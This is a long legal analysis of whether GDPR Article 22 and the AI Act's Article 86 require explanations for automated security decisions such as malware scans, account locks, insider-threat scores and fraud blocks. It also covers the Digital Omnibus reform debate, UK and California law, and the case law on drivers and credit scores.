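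Part of the confusion is about who explanations are for. Nadeem and colleagues divide the audience into users, designers and attackers, which leaves out the person the model flags. They count "end-users" among the users, but they define that group by its aim of improving an organisation's defences, which a locked-out customer does not share. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) is more careful, naming trust, causality, information and confidence as the main goals of explanation in malware detection and considering fairness and privacy more relevant to other applications.

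Oriaro and Mishra report that regulation prompted the use of explanation methods in 60% of cases. That figure seems to be a share of papers, since 102 of the 169 studies they reviewed reported it, so it is weak evidence of how many companies did this. They also found that tools chosen for compliance often favour simple models, which may miss some threats. A company that chooses a simple model for its malware scanner to comply with the GDPR may detect fewer threats to satisfy a duty it probably doesn't have.

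### The test

Suppose a company uses five tools. A malware scanner quarantines suspicious files, and a spam filter moves messages to a junk folder. A login system locks accounts when it detects a possible intruder. Monitoring software scores employees on the risk that they will steal data, and investigators review those with high scores. A fraud detection system blocks payments whose fraud score is above a threshold.

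The table compares the tools on the same questions. The "general notice" is the information that Articles 13 and 14 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) require for any use of personal data, including the purpose and legal basis of the use and how long the company keeps the data.

| | Malware scanner | Spam filter | Login lock | Insider-threat monitoring | Payment-fraud score |
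|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data? | Sometimes, such as user names | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decision about a person? | No, about a file | Usually not, about a message | Yes | Yes, once the score has consequences | Yes |
| Solely automated? | Yes | Yes | Yes, until someone reviews it | Usually not | Yes, if the payment fails before anyone looks |
| Legal or similarly significant effect? | No | Rarely | Depends on the account and the length of the lock | Yes, if the employee loses the job | Rarely for one payment, yes for a long freeze |
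| Exception, if Article 22 applies | None needed | Hard to find | Contract or a law | A law | Contract or a law |
| What the company must disclose | General notice, and the person's data on request | The same | The same, plus an explanation if the effect is significant | The same, plus an explanation if no one really reviewed the score | The same, plus an explanation if the effect is significant |

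The claim in the security literature fails for the first tool and nearly always for the second. For the other three, whether it holds depends on what the company does with the result. A fraud score that puts a payment in an analyst's queue is outside Article 22, but Article 22 probably applies if the score freezes someone's account for three weeks.

### The doubtful cases

If a scanner wrongly flags a program sold by a self-employed developer, his sales may stop, and he could argue that the scanner made a decision about him. His argument is stronger if the scanner judges files by who signed them, as Mohammed and Zhang's classifiers partly did. A bad reputation attached to a developer's own name is personal data and comes close to a judgement of his "reliability", one of the personal aspects that Recital 71 mentions. The GDPR does not protect legal persons, so a company that signed the program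 could not rely on it.

The scanner's vendor may also hold data it can't link to a person, such as a device number and a file's fingerprint. Under Article 11, a controller that can show it cannot identify a person does not have to answer access requests, unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible.

**The spam filter.** European regulators have moved towards a wide reading of "decision". In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*. The DSA is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The guidelines leave open the possibility that a platform makes an Article 22 decision when its software chooses which content to show a user, especially where this can have serious consequences.

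By analogy, a filter that hides a message could also make such a decision. Suppose an employer's filter deletes a job application, and the applicant hears nothing and loses her chance at the job. Recital 71 gives automated rejection of job applicants as one of its two examples, and it makes little difference to her whether recruitment software or a spam filter rejected her. But the filter judged the message rather than her suitability, and the employer could have avoided the harm by using a junk folder that someone checks daily. She would also have to find out what happened. The employer would struggle to find an exception, because it has no contract with her yet, and deleting applications unread is hardly necessary for entering into one.

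**The login lock.** A system that locks an account after five wrong passwords evaluates nothing about the owner, and its rule can be explained in one sentence. Recital 71 describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects", which would exclude this lock. But Article 22(1) covers any decision based solely on automated processing, whether or not it involves profiling, so its wording includes the lock if the effect is serious enough.

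Whether the effect is serious depends on what the account is for. An employee who can't log in until the help desk opens still gets paid, but a freelancer who loses the mailbox all her customers write to may lose much of her income within a week. The Dutch regulator has treated temporary blocks of Uber drivers on suspicion of fraud as prohibited decisions, though Uber has appealed. A company that wants to stay outside Article 22 should therefore measure how long its locks last, including the longest ones, because an average of 20 minutes would be no defence if one customer in a hundred waits for a month.

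**Insider-threat monitoring** software usually makes a recommendation, and a person decides. This keeps the company outside Article 22 only if that person really examines the case. The SCHUFA ruling held that a score can be a decision, but it concerned a score that a credit agency sold to banks, so it is unclear whether the ruling applies when one company both produces and uses the score. Still, a personnel department that dismissed everyone who scored above 90 would be relying on the score as heavily as the banks did.

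If Article 22 does apply, its exceptions are narrow. One is consent, but employees can seldom refuse it freely. Another is for decisions necessary for a contract, but it is hard to call an automatic dismissal necessary when the manager could have asked the employee about the files. The third is for decisions authorised by EU or member state law.

The employer has to tell employees about the monitoring even when Article 22 does not apply. A notice such as "We record file transfers to detect theft of company data" does that without revealing any rule. A request from someone already under investigation is harder to handle. Article 14 allows a controller to withhold the general notice if giving it would seriously impair the purpose of the processing, but only for data obtained from other sources. Article 13, which covers data collected from the person, has no such exception, and neither does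 Article 15. Unless national law provides one, the suspect can ask for his data. The employer can extend the usual one-month deadline by two months if the request is complex, but an unfinished investigation is not a valid reason for delay under the GDPR.

**The fraud score.** Having a card declined in a restaurant is embarrassing, but the customer can usually pay another way. A declined rent payment on the last day of the month may have legal consequences, as may repeated declines over several weeks because the same habit always affects the score. The classifier does not distinguish between these cases. One practical solution is to let it block any payment for an hour and require a person to decide on any longer block.

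### What the law allows for security

Recital 49 of the GDPR describes network and information security as a legitimate interest. Its examples include preventing unauthorised access and the spread of malicious code, and stopping denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system with traffic. The recital therefore helps a company justify processing personal data, as Recital 47 does for preventing fraud, but it doesn't exempt security teams from the GDPR, although they often quote it as if it did. Without a legal basis, the login system couldn't lawfully record even which phone a customer used.

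A legitimate interest in network security doesn't permit a decision under Article 22, because it is not one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2). The processing must also be "strictly necessary and proportionate". Recording which device opened which file probably meets that test, but recording every keystroke of 5,000 employees because one of them may be a thief probably doesn't. Recital 49 lists public authorities among those who can have this interest, but under Recital 47 they should not rely on it when performing their tasks, so a city's security team should look for another legal basis.

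When a company relies on a legitimate interest, a person can object to the processing under Article 21 for reasons arising from her particular situation. The company then has to show compelling grounds for continuing, which a security team will often have.

CIPL (2024), a policy group that speaks for large companies, complained that regulators read Recitals 47 and 49 too restrictively in their draft guidelines on legitimate interests, even though fraud and cyber threats constantly evolve. Some of that strictness is in the law itself, since both recitals contain the words "strictly necessary".

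A law can authorise the decision under Article 22(2)(b), and Recital 71 mentions fraud prevention and the security of a service as purposes. This is the most permissive provision for security, because the law can set its own suitable safeguards instead of those in Article 22(3). But the recital requires that the law authorise the decision "expressly", and that fraud monitoring follow the rules and recommendations of EU institutions or national oversight bodies. A statute that only requires banks to protect their systems is therefore a weak basis for freezing accounts automatically. The recital also says that such processing should "in any case" come with safeguards, including an explanation.

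Other provisions concern what a company may keep to itself:

- **Recital 63** lets a company protect trade secrets and software copyright as long as it doesn't refuse all information. The recital also cuts the other way. It describes a right to know the logic of "any automatic personal data processing", which would include the spam filter. Article 15(1)(h) is narrower, and a recital can't widen it.
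- **Article 15(4)** provides that the copy of a person's data must not harm the rights of others. An employer can use it to remove the name of the colleague who reported a suspected thief. It does not limit the information about automated decisions, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in the drivers' cases.
- **Article 23** lets EU or national law restrict the right of access and the other rights, including Article 22 itself, for purposes such as public security, preventing and detecting crime, and protecting the rights of others.

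Article 23 is the only one of these that can justify complete silence, and a company can rely on it only if a law provides for the restriction. That law must respect the essence of fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate. Where relevant, it must also specify the data and controllers it covers, the safeguards against abuse, and whether people are told about the restriction. Recital 19 says such restrictions on private bodies may be relevant to money laundering. A law could, for instance, stop a bank from telling a customer that it has reported him. Corporate network security is not on Article 23's list, so a law protecting it would need to serve one of the listed purposes, most plausibly preventing crime.

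Article 12 is less famous but may be the most useful provision in practice. Article 12(6) lets a company that reasonably doubts a requester's identity ask for more information to confirm it. Article 12(5) lets the company refuse or charge for manifestly excessive requests, particularly repetitive ones, but it has to prove that they are excessive.

### The objection from the security industry

In November 2017, six months before the GDPR took effect, Juraj Jánošík, head of the AI team at the Slovak antivirus company ESET, wrote on the company's site WeLiveSecurity that "transparency of our machine-learning models is the very last thing we need". He argued that criminals would use it to adjust their code until it got past the scanner. He also expected research on explaining models to take resources away from making them accurate.

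The argument can go further than his short post does. An applicant who learns that three credit cards lowered her score and cancels two may really have become a better risk, but a malware author who removes the feature that gave his program away leaves the program exactly as harmful as before. Explaining a credit score can therefore make the score work better, while explaining a malware verdict to its author can only make detection worse. Because a vendor runs the same model on millions of computers, one explanation can help an attacker evade detection on all of them. The people whose data he then steals are data subjects too, and the GDPR obliges companies to keep those data secure. On this view, a right to explanation sacrifices many people's privacy to satisfy a request from one person, who may well be the attacker.

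This is a good argument against requiring malware scanners to explain their decisions, but the GDPR hardly ever does so. Jánošík seems to have thought the same. He wrote that the legal problem belonged to "marketers and others" who process personal data on a large scale, and he mainly complained about where researchers would put their effort.

Later work has contradicted Jánošík on that point. The Heartbleed detector that missed every new attack had looked nearly perfect until Jacobs and colleagues used explanations to examine it. Jánošík also expected attackers to learn how the models work anyway. He considered several layers of protection the most important defence, and wanted testers to check how well products withstand attackers who know their detection methods. Explaining a decision to a customer is less risky if the product passes such a test.

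The objection is stronger for login systems and fraud scores, which can fall under Article 22 and whose operators do face thieves posing as customers. A bank can't reply that it has no legal obligation, so it has to work out how much it can safely disclose.

### A message to a locked-out customer

In the earlier example, the bank customer on holiday scored 30 points for an unknown phone, 25 for a foreign country and 20 for a new payee, against a threshold of 70. In this version, the lock lasts for weeks and her rent is due, so Article 22 applies, and the bank has a valid exception.

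At the moment of the lock, the bank doesn't know whether it is talking to the customer or to a thief. Recital 57 suggests identifying people by the credentials they use to log in, but these prove nothing if someone has stolen the password. The screen should therefore say only that the bank has locked the account for security reasons, how to prove one's identity and that an explanation will follow. Once the customer has shown her passport at a branch or on a video call, the bank can send this:

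> On 3 August at 02:10, our security software automatically locked your account. It checks every login for signs that someone else is using the account, and it found three. The login came from a phone you had not used with us before, it came from Portugal when you normally log in from Belgium, and it was followed by a transfer to a hotel you had never paid. Each sign raised a risk score, the phone most and the new payee least, and together they took it over the level at which we lock an account. If any of this is wrong, or there is a simple reason for it, you can tell us by phone, by post or at a branch. An employee who has the power to lift the lock will review your case and write to you with the result. You can also ask for a copy of your data or complain to the data protection authority.

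The customer now knows which of her data the software used, how it combined them and why that led to the lock, as the Court of Justice requires. She can contest the lock with a hotel booking. The message "We detected unusual activity" would not have been enough, since the bank could send it to anyone.

The message contains neither the points nor the threshold. If it did, a thief could calculate that no two of the three signals reach the threshold, because the pairs add up to 55, 50 and 45. He would then hide his location, which takes almost no effort, and keep using the unknown phone. From the current message, he can guess that hiding his location would help, but he has to risk a stolen account to find out whether it would help enough.

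The bank may want to add what would have changed the result, which the Court of Justice has suggested as one acceptable kind of explanation. "If you had logged in from Belgium, the account would have stayed open" is true, but it is what the thief most wants to know. Saying that the account would have stayed open if the customer had used their usual phone is equally true and much less useful to the thief, because he doesn't have the phone.

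A gang could still open its own accounts, trigger locks on purpose and compare the letters, each of which would describe one combination that caused a lock. This is slow at a bank, which checks the identity of new customers and has some protection against repeated requests under Article 12(5). It is much easier at a free mail provider, where anyone can open a hundred accounts in an afternoon, so the provider has better reasons to keep its answers short.

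The message stops being lawful if it leaves out something that mattered. Suppose the software had also matched the phone to a list of phones used in earlier thefts. The bank would not want to reveal that it keeps this list, but a message naming only the three other signals would be false. The bank could write that it used another fact about the phone that it considers secret, and submit that fact to the supervisory authority, which would decide how much the customer may learn. That could take months, and the list might be wrong about her, for instance if she bought the phone second-hand. An employee who can see the entry and ask her where she got the phone could settle the matter the same day.

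## The AI Act's right to explanation and the proposal to rewrite Article 22

If an analyst had properly reviewed the bank customer's login before locking her account, the bank would probably not have owed her an explanation under the GDPR, because that duty covers only fully automated decisions. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to an explanation even when software only contributed to a decision. That right would not help this customer, because it does not cover most of the software that companies use for security. The European Commission has also proposed a new wording for Article 22 of the GDPR that would make automatic locks easier to justify.

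### Who may ask, and for what

*Article 86*, in the AI Act Service Desk's official online edition of the law, lets a person ask for an explanation if an organisation took a decision about them "on the basis of the output" of certain AI systems. The system must have a use listed as high-risk in Annex III, such as recruitment, the monitoring of workers, credit scoring, school admissions or policing. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, as under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Since this last condition depends on the person's own view, an organisation can't refuse because it thinks the decision was fair.

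The request goes to the deployer, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* defines as whoever uses the system under their own authority. The company that built the system has no obligation to the person under this article.

The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Suppose a company dismisses an employee after its monitoring software flagged her. It could write:

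> Our software compares each employee's file transfers with their usual pattern. On 4 May it flagged you because you had copied 2,000 customer files, about 40 times your daily average. The flag started an investigation but did not decide the outcome. The head of security found that none of your tasks required these files, and dismissed you for that reason.

She can now reply that her manager had asked her to prepare a handover. The second half of the letter gives a person's reasons, which the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions doesn't cover.

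It is less clear how much the company must reveal about the score. The article requires an explanation of the system's "role", and a company could argue that "the software flagged you and a manager decided" is enough. Recital 171 of the AI Act supports a fuller answer, because the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. In a manual for businesses, the Austrian social ministry similarly describes an explanation as often necessary for claiming compensation or going to court.

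### Article 86 and the GDPR compared

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask | The controller, including an agency that only calculates a score | The deployer that took the decision |
| Technology | Any automated processing, even a hand-written points table | AI systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure |
| If a person took a meaningful part | No right, on the Amsterdam judges' reading | The right still applies |
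| Effect | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and the person must consider it harmful |
| What to explain | The data used, and the procedure and principles actually applied | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Trade secrets | A regulator or court weighs them | No specific rule |
| Fines | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Article 86 is not on the AI Act's list, so national law decides |

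Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so in practice it matters mostly for decisions in which a person took part. It could help someone like the Uber driver who had been interviewed, to whom the Amsterdam Court of Appeal denied an explanation of the software's logic. Uber would have to tell such a driver what its software had contributed, even if the interview was thorough.

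Recital 171 could weaken this because it refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, while Article 86 doesn't contain that word. An employer might say that the score was one of five things it considered. But a recital can't narrow an article, just as Recital 71 of the GDPR can't create a duty, so the employee has the better argument.

Credit scores bought from an agency are a harder problem, because the bank that refuses the loan may not be using the AI system itself, while the agency that uses it says it decides nothing. The SCHUFA ruling closed this gap in the GDPR, but nobody knows yet whether the Court of Justice would read "decision" in the AI Act the same way. The applicant can still use the GDPR against the agency, which may be why AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the AI Act's right to remain secondary to the GDPR's.

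### How the AI Act leaves out security

Article 86 excludes point 2 of Annex III, which covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. These systems are high-risk, so their makers have duties under the AI Act, but nobody can use Article 86 to demand an explanation from the operator. Few people lose much by this, because software that monitors the pressure in a water main rarely makes decisions about individuals. A household disconnected by a grid operator's software would have to rely on the GDPR.

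Most security software falls outside point 2 because, under Recital 55, components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" are not safety components. An intrusion detector at a power company is therefore not high-risk on this ground, although a program that protects the company's turbines from overheating may be.

Financial fraud has its own exception in Annex III, which lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". Article 86 therefore requires a bank to explain a loan refusal based on a credit score, but not an account freeze based on a fraud score. A lender could try to exploit this by using one model both to predict missed payments and to detect false applications. The exception should not cover such a model, because the lender also uses it to assess creditworthiness.

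Of the five security tools tested earlier, the malware scanner, the spam filter, the login lock and the payment-fraud score normally fall outside Article 86. Insider-threat monitoring probably falls within it, because Annex III covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate the behaviour of people in work-related relationships, and this entry has no exception for security. An employer whose software gives every employee a risk score would struggle to argue that it only protects files and doesn't evaluate staff. The preamble includes people who work through platforms in these relationships, so the entry probably also covers software that looks for cheating by drivers.

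Annex III also includes police and border systems, some of which the GDPR doesn't cover. A passenger still can't expect much from the right to explanation, because EU or national law may restrict it, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems that a state uses exclusively for national security.

### When the right applies

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. That summer the EU postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports. The Council adopted the amending law on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

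But the postponed duties are in Chapter III of the AI Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Service Desk marks the passages that the 2026 law changed, and it marks none in Article 86. On a literal reading, the right to explanation has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

An employer can still argue that it has no duty to explain yet. Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are also in Chapter III. The Commission's proposal postponed those rules together with the duties, so on this view no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. An employee would reply that Article 86 refers to a list in an annex, which is already available. Her reading fits the structure of the law, but she would probably have to go to court to establish it.

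Even if she is right, she may not know that she has anything to ask about. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, but that duty is among those postponed. Article 111 also exempts systems already in use before a cut-off date unless their design changes significantly, so an employer that keeps its old monitoring software unchanged might never have to give an explanation under Article 86.

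### The proposed wording of Article 22

The postponement was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission presented in November 2025 to cut the cost of complying with the EU's digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029. The part that would amend the GDPR is still under negotiation.

Article 22 now gives people a right "not to be subject to" solely automated decisions with serious effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the Commission's proposed version, a decision with such effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the same three cases.

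SPCR (2026), the Czech industry confederation, welcomes the new form because it replaces an ambiguous right with three explicit legal bases. EDRi (2026) objects that it turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The two forms are logically equivalent because "never, unless" and "only if" allow the same decisions. The Commission's wording would even make it harder to argue that Article 22 is only a right to object, because the conditions would clearly apply whether or not anyone objected. EDRi's worry is more about how judges would read a permission in doubtful cases, since courts usually interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might be less strict with conditions for something the law allows.

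The Commission also proposed a substantive change, under which a decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". At present, a critic can argue that the bank did not need to lock the account automatically because an analyst could have looked first. That argument would fail under the new wording. The critic could still argue that the bank should have texted the customer to confirm the payment, because a text message is also automated and an accompanying recital requires a controller to choose the less intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions.

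The change could save a lot of work. In the hypothetical service that locks 1,090 accounts a day, reviewing every lock beforehand at ten minutes each would take about 182 hours. If the bank locks first and reviews only on request, and 200 honest customers ask, the reviews would take about 33 hours. But roughly 800 other honest customers would stay locked out, including those who don't know they can ask. EDRi expects automated decisions to become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human review as a formality.

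People would keep the existing safeguards, including the right to contest the decision. The proposal also leaves the wording of Article 15(1)(h) unchanged, so people would still be entitled to the explanation that the Court of Justice requires. That explanation might become more important, because more people would have to decide afterwards whether a lock was worth contesting.

### Refusing access requests

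People obtain this explanation through an access request, and the Commission wants to let controllers refuse more of these requests. Article 12(5) already lets them refuse or charge a fee for "manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests. Under the proposal, as quoted in Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification*, a controller could also do so if someone abused their GDPR rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The controller would need only reasonable grounds to believe a request was excessive.

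AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that this would let people request their data only for data protection purposes. A blocked driver usually wants to work again, and Uber could argue that getting work back has nothing to do with protecting data. Ola made a similar argument in Amsterdam about requests backed by a union, and lost. If the block was solely automated, the driver would have a good reply, because the GDPR itself gives a right to contest such decisions. The reply is weaker if a person took part in the decision and the driver only wants a copy of the trip data to prepare a lawsuit.

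The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the proposal on 11 February 2026. noyb's *Digital Omnibus* reports that they questioned the need for the restrictions on access. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the two bodies welcomed a clearer definition of abuse but wanted it to depend on abusive intention. They pointed out that the GDPR also protects other fundamental rights. If abuse depended on abusive intention, the driver's wish to get back to work would not count against the request.

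The member states moved in the same direction. In the Council of the European Union's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), the Cypriot presidency warned that a lower burden of proof would affect people's rights and conflict with recent case law. The Council's draft of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), allows refusal where the controller can demonstrate an abusive intention.

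The examples in that draft could still cause trouble. One is a person who offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. This would cover a driver who writes "unblock my account and you can forget about my request", although that is an ordinary way to settle a dispute. Another is a request intended "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". Looking for evidence before a lawsuit shouldn't count, but a company's lawyers would probably argue that it does.

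### Where the negotiations stand

By the spring, the Council had mostly abandoned the new form of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the new wording, and the June draft restores the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions. However, the June draft's recital keeps the Commission's point about necessity, so the bank could still lock accounts automatically even if an analyst could have reviewed them.

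Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complains that the Council "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and so leaves more to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. The criticism has some merit, because a recital gives a company less certainty than an article. But the Court of Justice has the final say over how the law is interpreted. It read Article 22 as a prohibition, and it would also interpret any new wording.

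In late June the Council postponed its agreement after Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. It settled its position on 21 October. White's account of that position covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but not Article 22. The June wording is the best public guide to what the member states want on automated decisions, though it may have changed since. At least one other provision did change, because the June draft had dropped a special rule on using personal data for AI, and noyb's *AI* (2026) criticises the October text for containing one.

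Trade secrets were among the most disputed points in the Council. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* lists Germany, Portugal, Italy, Austria, Spain and France among the states that wanted stronger protection. The dispute concerned the Data Act, a separate law that gives users of connected products access to the data the products generate. Under the June draft, a manufacturer could refuse access if it showed a high risk that its secrets would leak to companies in countries with weak protection. This exception wouldn't help a credit agency withhold an explanation, because the Court's procedure would still apply.

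Negotiations between the institutions can begin only when Parliament has a position, and it had none on 22 October. Two of its committees published a joint draft on 25 June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the draft largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier committee draft proposed. If Parliament adopts this approach, the Commission's version of Article 22 will have few supporters in the negotiations.

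### Whether it would simplify anything

Businesses have a fair complaint that Article 22 is unclear. They waited five years for the Court to decide whether it was a prohibition, and the phrase "necessary for a contract" is still vague. SPCR argues that such ambiguity hinders both compliance and innovation. A clear rule on when a bank may lock an account automatically would help the bank, and perhaps also its customers, who could cite it too.

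The savings are harder to judge because the Commission published no impact assessment, an omission that many member states criticised. The evidence that access requests are a heavy burden is weak. *Digital Omnibus reality check*, by the privacy group noyb, cites the group's survey of companies' data protection officers, more than 70% of whom thought that people's data rights created no significant workload. noyb also found that controllers had not properly answered 83.5% of the access requests it analysed. That share may be lower among requests that never reach a campaign group, but even half of it would suggest that people ask for too little, or don't insist enough, rather than that they ask for too much.

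Robin Berjon, a technologist who works on digital policy, thinks a few provisions truly simplify the rules but more would work against the Commission's own aims. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, he argues that companies invest where the rules are dependable. By that standard, the clause on necessity is mixed, because it settles whether a human alternative matters but raises the question of which automated alternatives are "equally effective".

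### The United Kingdom and California

The UK's Articles 22A to 22D, added by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, go further than the Commission's proposal. They let a company take significant decisions automatically on most legal bases, including its own legitimate interests, unless special categories of data are involved. The company must inform the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

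These articles contain no general exception for security, and one rule is stricter for crime prevention. The 2025 Act created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, including detecting and preventing crime, for which a company needn't weigh its interests against the person's. But a company that relies on this list can't let software alone take a significant decision, so a bank that wants to freeze accounts automatically has to do the weighing. UK law gives the bank more leeway on disclosure, because the Data Protection Act 2018 lets it withhold information if giving it would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime.

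California's privacy regulator has included a security exception in its rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027. The rules cover decisions on lending, housing, education, health care and work, including the suspension of independent contractors. They apply when software replaces or nearly replaces human judgement. Human review takes a company outside the rules only if the reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

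A driver in California suspended by software alone could ask how it had used their data to reach that decision. The company may leave out trade secrets and anything that would compromise its ability to detect security incidents or resist fraud. Uber tried to withhold information on the same grounds in Amsterdam and lost because it had disclosed almost nothing. In the EU, a company that wants to withhold part of an explanation as a trade secret must show that part to a regulator or court. In California, the company can decide for itself what to withhold, and the driver has to persuade the regulator to investigate.

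## Is it a meaningful right? The cases compared

TeamBank refused OQ a loan in 2018, and it took until late 2025 for a court to list what SCHUFA must tell her about her score. The people in the other cases also had to wait, and most received less than they had asked for.

| Who asked | Did the law cover them? | What they received | Did secrecy prevail? | Could they contest the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
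| OQ, after a bank refused her a loan | Yes, because the Court of Justice treated SCHUFA's score as a decision | Her score and an outline of the method, then a judgment listing what SCHUFA must explain | In part: SCHUFA may keep its formulas, exact coefficients and comparison groups secret | Not while the loan mattered |
| CK, after a company refused her a €10 phone contract | Yes | A vague description, and a good score that did not fit the refusal | Not automatically: a regulator or court has to weigh it | Not with that answer |
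| Three drivers Uber removed for fraud | Yes, because the human review was "symbolic" | No real reasons by October 2023 for the two who went back to court | No | They proved the removal unlawful, but not that they were honest |
| A fourth Uber driver | No, because Uber had held an interview | A description of the alleged behaviour | The court did not need to decide | Yes, in the interview, but Uber still removed the driver |
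| Three Ola drivers | Yes, for a fraud score and an earnings profile | A court order to disclose the factors and their weight | No | Their case was only about information |
| 171 Uber drivers, through a French rights organisation | Yes, according to the Dutch regulator | An end to the practices, and a fine that goes to the state | Not at issue | Only through a separate claim for compensation |
| A Belgian organisation, on air passenger screening | Not under the GDPR, but under the passenger directive | For passengers, a right to a general account of how the screening works | It can, where State security is at stake | In court, if a passenger finds out about the match |
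| Foreigners whom Hungary classed as security risks | Not under the GDPR, but under the right to a court | One sentence, or a new opinion that they were no longer a risk | In part | Some no longer needed to |

There is no sign in any of the GDPR cases that an explanation got anyone the loan or contract they had been refused, or got them their work back. The drivers whom Uber had to reinstate in 2021 won by default judgment. The cases are a biased sample, because when a bank explains a refusal well and corrects a wrong entry, there is no court judgment to count.

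### The critics' case

In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which people have a right that looks like a remedy but does little for them. They compare it with online consent, where websites treat a click as a free choice even though few people read the privacy policies and nobody can negotiate them. A company could likewise send every rejected applicant a letter that correctly explains the decision, without changing how it makes decisions.

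To use an explanation, a person has to ask for it, understand it and judge whether it reveals a mistake, and most people lack the time, money and expertise to do so. Even those who manage it may not change the result. The commentary *Right to explanation* notes that the GDPR allows a human reviewer to decide again, but the reviewer may well reach the same decision.

Explanations may also be least reliable for the people who ask for them. Edwards and Veale expect many of these people to be unusual cases, and methods such as LIME describe a complex model through a simpler one that smooths over unusual cases. For example, a bank's simple model might match its real classifier for 9,500 of 10,000 customers with locked accounts. If 10% of those 9,500 customers and 40% of the other 500 ask for a reason, the bank sends 1,150 explanations. About one in six would come from a simple model that disagreed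 with the classifier about that customer, compared with one in 20 if every locked customer received an explanation. Edwards and Veale pointed out in 2017 that there was no research on whether the people who ask are the hard cases.

An explanation of one decision also can't show how a classifier treats a group. Suppose a lender refuses 20% of applicants from one district and 10% of everyone else. A refused applicant learns, truthfully, that her income and credit cards counted against her. Even the 25 comparable cases that the Vienna court's expert wanted for CK would hardly reveal the pattern. If 12 came from the district and 13 from elsewhere, she could expect two or three refusals from the district and one from elsewhere, a difference that could easily be chance. An auditor with 5,000 files from each group would find about 1,000 refusals from the district and 500 from elsewhere, and could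 then check whether income explains the gap.

Edwards and Veale would therefore put more effort into building better systems and checking them as a whole. The GDPR already requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing, which it defines in almost the same words that Article 22 uses for automated decisions. If the assessment indicates a high risk, the company must consult the supervisory authority, which can ban the system. An outside body could also certify the software or the people who use it. Regulators and campaign groups could test a system for accuracy and bias without waiting for anyone to complain.

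They admit that these remedies have problems too, since regulators were already overstretched, impact assessments can turn into form-filling, and privacy seals had a poor record. A year later, in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) accepted that useful information about a model's logic is easier to produce than people commonly think, but they still feared "an illusion of remedy".

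The right is also easy to avoid because it is limited to solely automated decisions. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's human review and denied the drivers any access to information about the algorithm, as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius report. Three of them won on appeal two years later. A company that adds a reviewer to every decision can force each person to argue about what the reviewer did, which only the company knows.

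People also can't ask about an automated decision if they don't know that a machine made it. If software never shows someone a job advertisement, she doesn't know there is anything to complain about. The GDPR requires companies to tell people about the automated decisions it covers, but they don't always do so. Custers and Heijne (2022), in *The right of access in automated decision-making*, describe a man in Spain who asked for his data after Caixabank's payments company refused him a credit card. The Spanish regulator found that the company had not told him that the decision was automated or explained its logic, and ordered it to give him a complete answer.

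### The defenders' case

Defenders reply that the right was never meant to work alone. Kaminski, an American law professor, argues that individual rights and oversight of the whole system should work together. For example, a regulator can use complaints to decide where to look, and a company can use information from an impact assessment to explain a decision. Mike similarly argues that methods for explaining models are legally necessary, because people need usable information to contest a decision, but are not enough without genuine human oversight and impact assessments.

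Some early predictions were also too pessimistic. Many scholars, including Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, had expected the provisions to go unenforced. Then the Amsterdam court ordered Ola to explain a fully automated decision. FPF (2022), a think tank's report on decisions by courts and regulators, found that authorities had rarely enforced the older European rule on automated decisions, and that cases increased after 2018.

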